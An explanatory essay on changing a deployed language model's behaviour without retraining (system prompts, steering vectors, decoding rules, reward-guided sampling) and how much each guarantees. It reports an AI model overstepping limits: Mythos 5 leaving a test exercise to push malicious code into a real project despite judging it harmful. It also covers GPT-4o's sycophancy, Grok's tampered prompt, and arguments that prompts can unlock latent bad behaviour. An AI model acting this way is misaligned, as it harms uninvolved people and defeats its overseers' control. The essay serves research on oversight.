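# Changing a deployed AI model's behaviour without changing its weights, and what that guarantees

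## What can be changed about a model while its weights stay fixed?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. How it does so depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. Training is slow and expensive, and many companies that build products on a model cannot retrain it because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The operator, who runs the model for users, therefore often changes something around the weights instead. Researchers publish such techniques under several names (inference-time control, test-time alignment, training-free alignment). These are all deployment-time methods, which change what a deployed model does while its weights stay the same.

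A commercial chatbot's output depends on the model's weights, but also on hidden instructions, documents that the software looks up, changes to the model's internal calculation, and the rules for picking words. Camargo (2026) summarises this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* as "Model ≠ Deployed System". A model's configuration is its weights together with everything else in force when it runs, so two configurations with the same weights can behave quite differently.

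### One request, from text to action

Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant on its website, and a customer types: "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

The operator's software puts a system prompt in front of the customer's question. This is a block of instructions that the customer usually does not see. The pharmacy might use it to tell the assistant not to recommend doses and to send difficult questions to a pharmacist. The software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the instructions and the question as one input, with markers to show which is which. Writing a system prompt is the simplest deployment-time method, and it works only by changing the model's input.

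Next comes the calculation. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute an update and adds it to the list. The numbers that arise along the way are the activations. Weights are the same for every customer; activations are new for every request. This is where a steering vector attaches. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe the common recipe. The operator runs the model on a set of texts that show some trait, such as caution, and on a second set that lack it, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v. When the model later handles a real request, the software changes the activations h at a chosen layer to

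h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

After its last layer, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To convert the logits into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total of the results. It then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token, until the answer is complete. Turning probabilities into text is called decoding, and an operator can control it by adding values to the logits before each draw.

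Suppose that after the words "You should", a model gives "ask" a probability of 60%, "take" 30% and "avoid" 10%. The operator then subtracts 2 from the logit of "take", which multiplies its probability by about 0.14 before rescaling. After rescaling, the probabilities are roughly 81% for "ask", 5% for "take" and 14% for "avoid", so "take" is unlikely but still possible. Camargo contrasts this kind of soft reweighting with hard suppression, which sets the probability of a prohibited token to exactly zero.

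Reward-guided sampling brings in a second model. A reward model reads an answer and gives it a score, as a stand-in for the answer's true quality or safety. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the software draws N complete answers to the ibuprofen question from the unaltered model (the reference model, written π_ref), scores each one, and shows the customer only the winner. The scores can also act earlier, while the answer is still growing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule for this, in which the chance of the next token is proportional to

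π_ref(next token | text so far) × exp(w × reward of the text with that token added)

with w setting how much the reward counts. This is the same operation as adding to a logit, with a reward model supplying the number to add, so the border between decoding control and reward-guided sampling is a soft one. Picking among finished answers has an obvious limit, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out: the best of N can be no better than what the frozen model is able to write.

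Some assistants also act. The pharmacy's might be able to place an order or to pass the customer on to a pharmacist, and then there is one more step at which an operator can intervene. A rule that gives each possible answer or action a probability in a given situation is called a policy. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, altered the policies of game-playing agents that had learned by trial and error to score points. They trained classifiers, small models that estimate whether an available action involves, say, deception or killing, and blended the two sets of probabilities:

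π(action) = (1 − α) × P_agent(action) + α × P_classifier(action)

At α = 0 the agent acts as before, and at α = 1 its actions depend only on the classifiers. In between, the outcome depends on the probabilities each assigns to the possible actions. If the pharmacy's agent assigns 90% to placing the order and 10% to calling the pharmacist, while the classifier assigns 20% and 80%, an even blend still favours the order, by 55% to 45%.

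Freezing a model's weights therefore constrains its behaviour much less than the term suggests. Camargo proves that, for a single token, a suitable rule on the logits can turn the model's probabilities into any other distribution over tokens that already had nonzero probability.

### How researchers sort the field

There are many more variants than these five. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) sorts more than 230 papers from 2020 to 2026 into seven categories on three tiers. External controls, which act outside the model, are context engineering (system prompts, examples, retrieved documents), guardrails (separate filters that check inputs or outputs) and decoding strategies. Internal manipulations, which act inside the model, are representation engineering (including steering vectors), unlearning and pruning. System-level orchestration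 has one category, multi-agent systems, in which several models debate or check one another.

The classification is a useful overview, but it does not quite match the methods that leave the weights fixed. Pruning deletes weights, individually or in groups, and so changes the model itself. Unlearning leaves the weights fixed only when it suppresses knowledge while the model runs, and Bai and colleagues note that the knowledge often remains in the model. Overriding an agent's choice of action does not fit naturally into any of the seven categories. It comes more from research on reinforcement learning (training by reward) than from work on chatbots.

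The surveys also disagree about whether decoding strategies work on proprietary models. Bai and colleagues say they do, because they treat the model as a black box. Si and colleagues restrict them to models with public weights, because the strategies need the logits. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise marks every method that intervenes during decoding as unusable on closed models. The stricter view seems right for any method that rewrites the probabilities of all tokens, at least for an outside customer who receives only text. Such a customer can still use best-of-N, which needs only finished answers. These limits don't apply to the developer, who can access every part of its own model.

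| Method | What it changes | What the operator must be able to reach | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model reads | The input | A longer input to process |
| Steering vector | Activations at chosen layers | The activations, to read and to alter | An addition at each chosen layer |
| Decoding control | Next-token probabilities | The logits | Anything from a simple sum to a second run of the model for each token |
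| Best-of-N | Which finished answer the user sees | Finished answers and a reward model | N answers to write and N to score |
| Action override | The probability of each action | The agent's action probabilities | Classifier scores for every available action |

### What it costs, and why operators do it

Si and colleagues timed several of these methods on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The unaltered model took 8.62 seconds per answer on a set of conversation questions. Adding a system prompt raised the average input from 86 tokens to 216, but the time fell slightly, to 8.45 seconds, because the answers were shorter. With one steering vector, the model took 8.00 seconds per answer, and with another it took 10.77. It needed about 27 milliseconds per token with either vector and with none, so steering itself added almost no time, and the second vector was slower because it made the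 answers longer.

Decoding methods can require more computation. ROSE runs the model a second time under a prompt meant to bring out bad behaviour, then lowers the scores of the tokens that prompt favours. It took 19.31 seconds, or twice as long per token. Best-of-N with sixteen candidates takes sixteen answers' worth of computing, although a provider with spare machines can generate them in parallel to keep the customer's wait short.

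These are small sums next to the price of training, which also needs data and leaves the operator with a new model to test. Changing a prompt can also be quick. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous model the next day, which took around 24 hours.

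An instruction can be removed as quickly as it was added. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. It removed the instruction on April 20 after finding that coding quality had declined. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, and that only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality.

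Si and colleagues add a reason for large providers to use these methods, which is that one model can serve a bank under strict rules and a games company under loose ones, without either customer's settings affecting the other's. *Position* (2026), an essay on how alignment research could serve censors, notes that a malicious operator can also install, adjust or remove such controls without retraining, and describes the control they provide as shallow.

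### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Bai and colleagues write of context engineering, guardrails and decoding that "None of these methods can provide formal safety guarantees in isolation." In the same survey, they say that one decoding method, which adds random noise to the logits to protect private data, does provide formal guarantees. Both statements can be true, because people use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things.

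A guarantee about a model's behaviour is often a failure rate measured on a test. If a factory tests 300 smoke alarms picked at random from a large batch and all of them sound, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the batch would fail in a real fire, provided the test smoke resembles the smoke from real fires. For language models, the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the model answers harmfully. It is much harder to make this test resemble real use, because people who want harmful answers look for requests that the testers never thought of.

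A relative guarantee limits the risk of the altered system to some multiple of the risk of the model or models it draws on. Even if the guarantee is reliable, it doesn't tell users how risky the altered system is unless they know the risk of those models. For example, a method might provably multiply the chance of a harmful answer by at most eight. If the reference model gives one harmful answer in 10,000, the altered system gives at most eight in 10,000. If the reference model gives one in five, the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out.

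Other bounds hold if a scoring function is correct. In several of the methods above, that function is a reward model or a classifier, and both make mistakes. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained, for example, were right 88.8% of the time on average. When the scores are wrong, a method can run exactly as designed and still exceed its bound, because the theorem behind the bound, though valid, assumes correct scores.

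The last meaning is a hard rule about the form of the output. A date field that accepts only eight digits will always reject "next Tuesday", but it will accept the wrong birthday. Software can impose the same sort of rule on a language model by setting a token's probability to zero, or by permitting only tokens that keep the output in a fixed format. The rule holds for any model and any user, as long as the software enforcing it works. But it restricts tokens, and harm usually comes from what the text means. A model that cannot produce a prohibited word as one token may still spell it from smaller pieces, or make the same point in other words.

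Each of the four guarantees depends on a different assumption: that future requests resemble the test, that the reference model was safe to begin with, that the scores are right, or only that the filter runs. Which of these guarantees does a frozen model with an added method provide, and are any of them due to the weights being frozen?

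## How firmly does a system prompt bind a model?

A system prompt works because a language model computes its next-token probabilities from everything in its input, including the system prompt and the user's question. If the pharmacy deletes its instruction not to recommend doses, the model uses the same weights but computes the probabilities from the question alone. The probabilities change, and an answer that begins "Take 400 mg" may go from unlikely to likely.

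An instruction in a system prompt makes some answers less likely, and how much less depends on what the model learned in training. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the precedence of a system prompt is "not directly programmed but learned". Nothing in the process of generating an answer compares that answer with the instruction. Engineers often describe system prompts in the same terms as ordinary computer permissions, but permissions are checked by a program: when a cashier tries to open the payroll file, the program looks up the cashier's permissions and blocks the request.

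A system prompt has some effect even on a model that was never trained to follow instructions. A model trained only to continue text tends to match the style of what came before, so it will usually continue a polite advice column as a polite advice column. Pan and colleagues describe a 2023 method, URIAL, that gave such models one system prompt and three worked examples, and got results comparable to those of models that developers had trained further to be assistants. That further training also teaches a model to treat certain text as instructions, and both tendencies come from the model's weights.

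### Ranking the operator above the user

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't help the pharmacy much if the model follows the customer's instructions just as readily. To address this, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on made-up conflicts in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), so that the operator's text would take priority over the user's, and the user's over text from tools, such as a web page the model has looked up. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a similar chain of command, and developers typically enforce it through dedicated training.

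The model can tell operator from user only by markers in the input, and it learns what those markers mean in training. In the format that DeepSeek published for its R1 model in early 2025, the system prompt sat at the front of the conversation with no marker of its own. Mu and colleagues infer that obeying system prompts was not one of DeepSeek's priorities. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, further on realistic system prompts and about 30,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It then beat R1 on every one of their benchmarks, and also beat GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its own hierarchy methods.

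Models differ in how closely they follow a system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which channel an instruction came through. In the Gemma 4 family, the larger models gave more weight to the system prompt. An operator who moves a prompt from one model to another can't assume the new model will follow it as closely.

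### What tests of adherence have found

The simplest test is to have the system prompt and the user contradict each other. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts that asked, for example, for at least ten sentences, while the user asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, tested each conflict again with the two instructions swapped, and used a program to check the answers of six models from 2024. Given only one instruction, the models complied 75% to 91% of the time. In a conflict, the share of answers that satisfied only the system prompt's instruction averaged from 9.6% for the worst model to 45.8% for the best. The remaining answers did not all follow the user, because the measure is strict and counts an answer half in English and half in French, for example, as satisfying neither side.

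Geng and colleagues also labelled the two instructions and added a sentence saying which should take priority. GPT-4o's rate rose from 47% to 71% with that sentence in the system prompt, and to 75% with it in the user's message. This result is harder to explain away, because the sentence should have worked better in the system prompt if the system prompt had special authority.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, running each conflict five times. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, while Qwen 3 235B, an open model, scored 60.4%. The two studies used different conflicts, so the gap between 46% and 98% does not measure progress exactly, but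 it is too large to leave much doubt that models have improved. Even a model that scores 98.3% would break the system prompt's rules about 17 times in every thousand conflicts like those in the test.

Compliance also varied widely between rules. Models kept to restrictions on topic and opinion 94% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time. The pharmacy's assistant may well be better at staying on the subject of medicines than at not using the ordering system.

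The wording of a rule also affects how often models follow it, and stricter wording doesn't always help. McCauley and colleagues tested 99 conflicts at three levels of strictness. Models followed a plainly stated rule 78% of the time, and 93% of the time when added clauses told them to ignore attempts to override it. When the prompt also prescribed the exact words of a refusal, the score fell to 85%, and for DeepSeek V3.1 it fell from 89% to 41%. To pass at this last level, a model had to give the scripted refusal as well as follow the rule, so some of the drop may come from models that refused in their own words. An operator can evidently gain a lot by rewriting a sentence or two, but would have to test the prompt to find out which ones.

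A model can also fail to follow a system prompt because it has too many rules, even if none of them conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between one and twenty rules of the form "if the player does this, print that". The rules did not contradict each other, and no user tried to make the model break them. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules approached twenty. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, was clearly more robust than GPT-4o. Real prompts have fewer rules than the hardest of these, but the public ones that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 checkable rules on average. Errors also accumulate across rules, so a model that follows each of twenty applicable rules 95% of the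 time, independently of the others, will follow all twenty only 36% of the time.

System prompts also seem to bind less firmly in long conversations, though the evidence for this is thinner. Mu and colleagues put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the request. When the examples came as separate turns of a conversation, their retrained Llama failed more often as the number grew. When the same examples came in a single message, adding more did not have this effect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two other benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which adherence fell as the input grew longer and the instructions more complex. *IH-Benchmark* covers newer models, but it uses a single user message in each test, as *Control Illusion* did. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that failures become harder to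 study when many turns separate a rule from the instruction that conflicts with it. A score of 98% on single exchanges is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave a hundred exchanges into a conversation.

### Grok: small edits with large effects

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to posts on the social network X. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also said the change had bypassed its review process for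 prompts. The model could not distinguish an authorized instruction from an unauthorized one, because both arrive as text in the same place.

The second incident was worse. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI instead blamed a software update on the night of July 7 that brought a set of old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

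To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. The company singled out three lines, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in the response. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise the tone of earlier posts in a thread over its "core values", and so to reinforce hate speech that users had already written.

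None of the three lines is an instruction to produce hate speech, and two of them could appear in an ordinary shopping assistant's prompt. They did harm in combination with the model's weights and what users had posted, so reading a prompt is a poor substitute for testing it. This evidence comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few deleted lines instead of its model. But Musk also blamed the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a July 12 post in which he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but had failed because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

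### GPT-4o: a prompt as a first repair

OpenAI ran into the same limit in April 2025, when it tried to fix a flattering version of GPT-4o through the system prompt before rolling back the update.

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first described the prompt as a cause too. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes him as writing that the company launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". The earlier prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of the conversation, which is close to one of the lines xAI later blamed in July.

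OpenAI's longer account, published on May 2, concerns training instead. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The two explanations are compatible, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* OpenAI promised to change both training and system prompts. But if the new prompt had been enough, the company would have had little reason to replace the model as well.

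*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested this more systematically, with similar results. It searched Claude models for unwanted habits picked up from their training data, and repeated the search with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for these models. The prompts made the habits much rarer but did not remove them.

### Mythos 5: facts that changed the answers but not the actions

In both of those cases a company was trying to change how a chatbot talks, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to deal with a model's actions. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports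 unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, all with internet access on and the company's usual cyber safeguards off. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. One possible explanation is that it was mistaken, in which case better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. When a task grows too long for a model's input, the software has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code, then added to this summary up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the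 maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it what it thought of the plan.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

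The model's input did matter, since an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas many relevant facts had stopped none. An operator who expects a model to infer the rule from the facts is relying on a method that failed completely here. The 12% isn't a failure rate for system prompts, because the prohibition was in a summary of the model's own work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often appear in the system or user prompt. Training in the instruction hierarchy might give them more force there, but the replay did not test that.

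Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they would say, if asked, that an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5, one of the six, may do this because its safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check.

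In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognize that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that rather than from better training.

### Is there a limit that no prompt can pass?

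These findings are about particular models, and a better-trained model might do better. But Wolf, Wies and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that there is a limit in principle, because if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can make that behaviour likely.

Their argument treats the model as a mixture of two imaginary models, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

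P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where α is the small share of the bad one. As the input grows, the mixture shifts towards whichever component makes that input more probable, just as a doctor's opinion shifts towards the disease that better fits the symptoms. Suppose that each sentence of some text is, on average, e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After n such sentences, the odds of the bad component against the good one are about

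α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

The exponential eventually outgrows any small starting value. With α at one in a million and β = 1, the odds are even after 14 sentences and reach 99 to 1 after 19. If training makes the bad component another million times rarer, reaching even odds takes only 14 more sentences. Similarly, a protective system prompt lowers the starting odds by some finite factor, which enough further text can cancel.

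The conclusion depends on the model being a mixture, because non-zero probability alone would not be enough. If a model swears at random in 1% of its answers, whatever its input, swearing has non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more common. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a bad component that persists through the conversation and that text can reveal at a steady rate β. Real networks are not literally built this way. Whether one behaves enough like such a mixture is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between behaviours. Training might also teach a model to give less weight to evidence in the user's text than to evidence in the operator's, which is the aim of the instruction hierarchy.

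The theorem proves that a prompt exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it. Every model also has a maximum input length, and an operator can set a lower one, so if β is small enough, the required prompt would be too long to fit. In the example above, though, the limit would have to be below 14 sentences to prevent even odds, which is too short for most useful assistants.

The theorem also applies to retrained models wherever the mixture assumption holds, so it gives no reason to prefer retraining to prompting. Converting logits into probabilities never produces an exact zero, so a retrained model also keeps some chance of producing any given sentence. The theorem doesn't cover anything that acts after the model has computed its probabilities, such as a decoding rule that sets some of them to zero or a separate filter on finished answers. A system prompt can also fail without a determined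 opponent. Mu and colleagues' adventure game had no hostile players, and nobody in the AISI exercise was trying to persuade Mythos 5 to attack a stranger.

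## How does a steering vector work, and how reliably?

In most direct comparisons so far, a plain prompt has done better than a steering vector, even though steering seems like the firmer control. A system prompt changes a model's activations only through text, so its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to instructions. With steering, the software adds a vector directly to the activations on every request, and users can't remove it by typing.

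### Building the vector

The most studied method is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) described the steps and tested the method on a wide range of traits. The operator first collects multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. To build a vector for caution, the pharmacy might ask what to tell a customer who has missed a dose, with the options "(A) Check with the pharmacist first" and "(B) Just take two next time".

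The software gives the model this question twice, once with A filled in as the answer and once with B. The two inputs are the same up to the final letter, so any difference in the activations at that letter comes from the choice of answer. The software reads those activations at one layer and subtracts the incautious set from the cautious one. After doing this for a few hundred questions, it averages the differences:

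v = average of (activations with the cautious answer − activations with the incautious answer)

The cautious answer should be A in half of the questions and B in the other half. Otherwise, v would partly measure the difference between the letters A and B. When a customer asks a question, the software adds αv to the activations at the same layer.

Real activations have thousands of numbers for each token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three questions give the differences (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1). Their average is v = (2, 1). If a new request has activations h = (1, 3), then steering with strength α = 1 moves them to (3, 4), α = 2 to (5, 5) and α = −1 to (−1, 2).

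Now suppose the first number tracks caution and the second tracks formality. The cautious answers to these questions also happened to be more formal, so the vector will make the model both more cautious and more formal.

The average can also hide conflicting results from different questions. The differences (6, 1), (−3, 3) and (3, −1) have the same average, (2, 1), but the second lowers the first number instead of raising it. An operator who looks only at v can't tell which set of questions it came from.

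### Choosing a layer and a strength

Tan and colleagues tried every layer on questions set aside for the purpose. Nearly the same layer did best for many different traits, and they settled on layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B. They had expected the best layer to vary by trait, because they thought different layers would represent a text at different levels of abstraction.

The vector's strength is harder to choose. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts at many different strengths and had another model judge the resulting 1.4 million answers. As the strength increased, the share of successful answers first rose and then fell. When the concept was using emojis, for example, the answer contained none if the vector was too weak and broke down into a row of emojis if it was too strong.

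Between 11% and 23% of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and how the vector was built. These averages include strengths that were plainly too weak or too strong, so an operator who tunes the strength for one concept should do better. But the success rate across all concepts stayed low at every strength, so no single setting worked well in general. For some concepts, a small increase in strength turned too little steering into too much. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer (7% to 15% success) than habits such as giving an explicit warning (13% to 30%), although a program could check the surface features far more easily.

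Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations during the first few tokens of an answer. On concepts absent from its training, it scored about 0.7 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Software could use such a classifier to abandon a bad strength early and try another, which takes much less computation than writing and judging the whole answer.

Another approach is conditional steering, in which the strength depends on the activations themselves. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a prompt asking for some trait. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small add-on that sets the strength token by token:

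h′ = h + α × λ(h) × v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The add-on learns w, a list of numbers, and b, a single number. To compute w·h, the software multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the results. When w·h + b is negative, λ is zero and the software does not change that token's activations. The add-on has to be trained, but the model's own weights stay fixed.

### How often the vector pushes the wrong way

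To measure reliability, Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, on traits such as flattery and a preference for short-term rewards. For each question, they measured how much higher the model's logit was for the answer showing the trait than for the answer without it. If steering works, this gap should grow with steering strength. For several traits, the gap shrank on almost half of the questions.

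The answer letters caused part of the trouble. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though the training questions had balanced the two. Balancing the questions evidently stops a vector from favouring one letter outright, but it doesn't make the vector work equally well for both.

Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts, adding an instruction to show or suppress the trait. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though less well on average, and a few traits became hard to steer. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for operators, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

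Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 36 traits in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% for the most reliable trait to 50% for the least. At 50%, adding the vector is no more likely to move an answer in the intended direction than subtracting it. These figures include even small movements in the wrong direction, which did not necessarily change the answer the model chose.

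Collecting more questions would probably not have helped. Braun and colleagues built vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions, and these vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity was above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. Rewording the training prompts changed the vector's direction much more, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but the new vectors worked about as well as the old ones and failed on the same traits.

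Agreement among the individual differences was a better predictor of how well steering worked. In the two-dimensional example, the first set of differences has cosine similarities of 0.89, 0.95 and 0.95 with v, and the second set has 0.96, −0.32 and 0.71. Traits whose differences agreed, as in the first set, were easier to steer, with larger effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along v instead of overlapping. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that many traits have no single straight direction for a vector to capture.

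Most of this evidence comes from old models, but the pattern has lasted. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 sets of questions. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each vector:

(length of v)² / (variance of activations with the trait + variance of activations without it)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. In artificial activations made with a known direction for the trait, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the averaging recovered that direction. This suggests that vectors often fail because they don't point in the trait's direction.

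An operator can calculate this ratio before deployment, and should probably avoid steering a trait that scores badly. But a good ratio only means that the trait steers well on average. It doesn't predict which customers' questions will be steered in the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used only multiple-choice questions, where an answer can't become rambling or incoherent.

### Steering against a plain prompt

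Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting, the simplest alternative, on answers that models wrote freely. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to get two Gemma 2 models to work each one into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the request scores zero overall.

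A prompt asking for the concept scored 0.894 on average, while vectors that Wu and colleagues built by subtracting averages scored 0.239. Making any of the vectors stronger always made the answers less relevant, so the operator could not match the prompt's score just by increasing the strength.

Much of the argument that followed was about sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features. Each feature has its own direction, so an operator can pick a ready-made direction instead of writing questions. Sparse autoencoders had scored only 0.165. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled that score by choosing features according to their effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using tagged posts from the Stack Exchange forums and came close to the score of LoRA, a form of retraining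 that takes little compute. Their method still fell short of prompting, though they point out that the comparison is a little unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's conditional add-on that acts at every layer, scored higher than the prompt. The scores in the table are out of 2, and the single-layer methods act at layer 20.

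| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (conditional, every layer) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA retraining | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A-PSR won by putting more of the concept into the answers, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more broadly, comparing 23 methods on the same two models. It combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, into one figure. No steering method put more of the concept into the answers than the prompt did without also causing more side effects overall.

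On the smaller model, for example, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and the prompt raised it by 0.96, but A-PSR lowered relevance by 0.48 points and the prompt by only 0.11. The combined figure weights all side effects equally, and some steering methods beat the prompt on particular abilities. An operator who needs a very strong effect, or who cares about only one of those abilities, could reasonably choose steering.

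The operator can also combine a prompt with a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte tested models on formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections. With the instruction in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time. Adding a conditional vector at one layer raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the same combination raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8%, but coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100.

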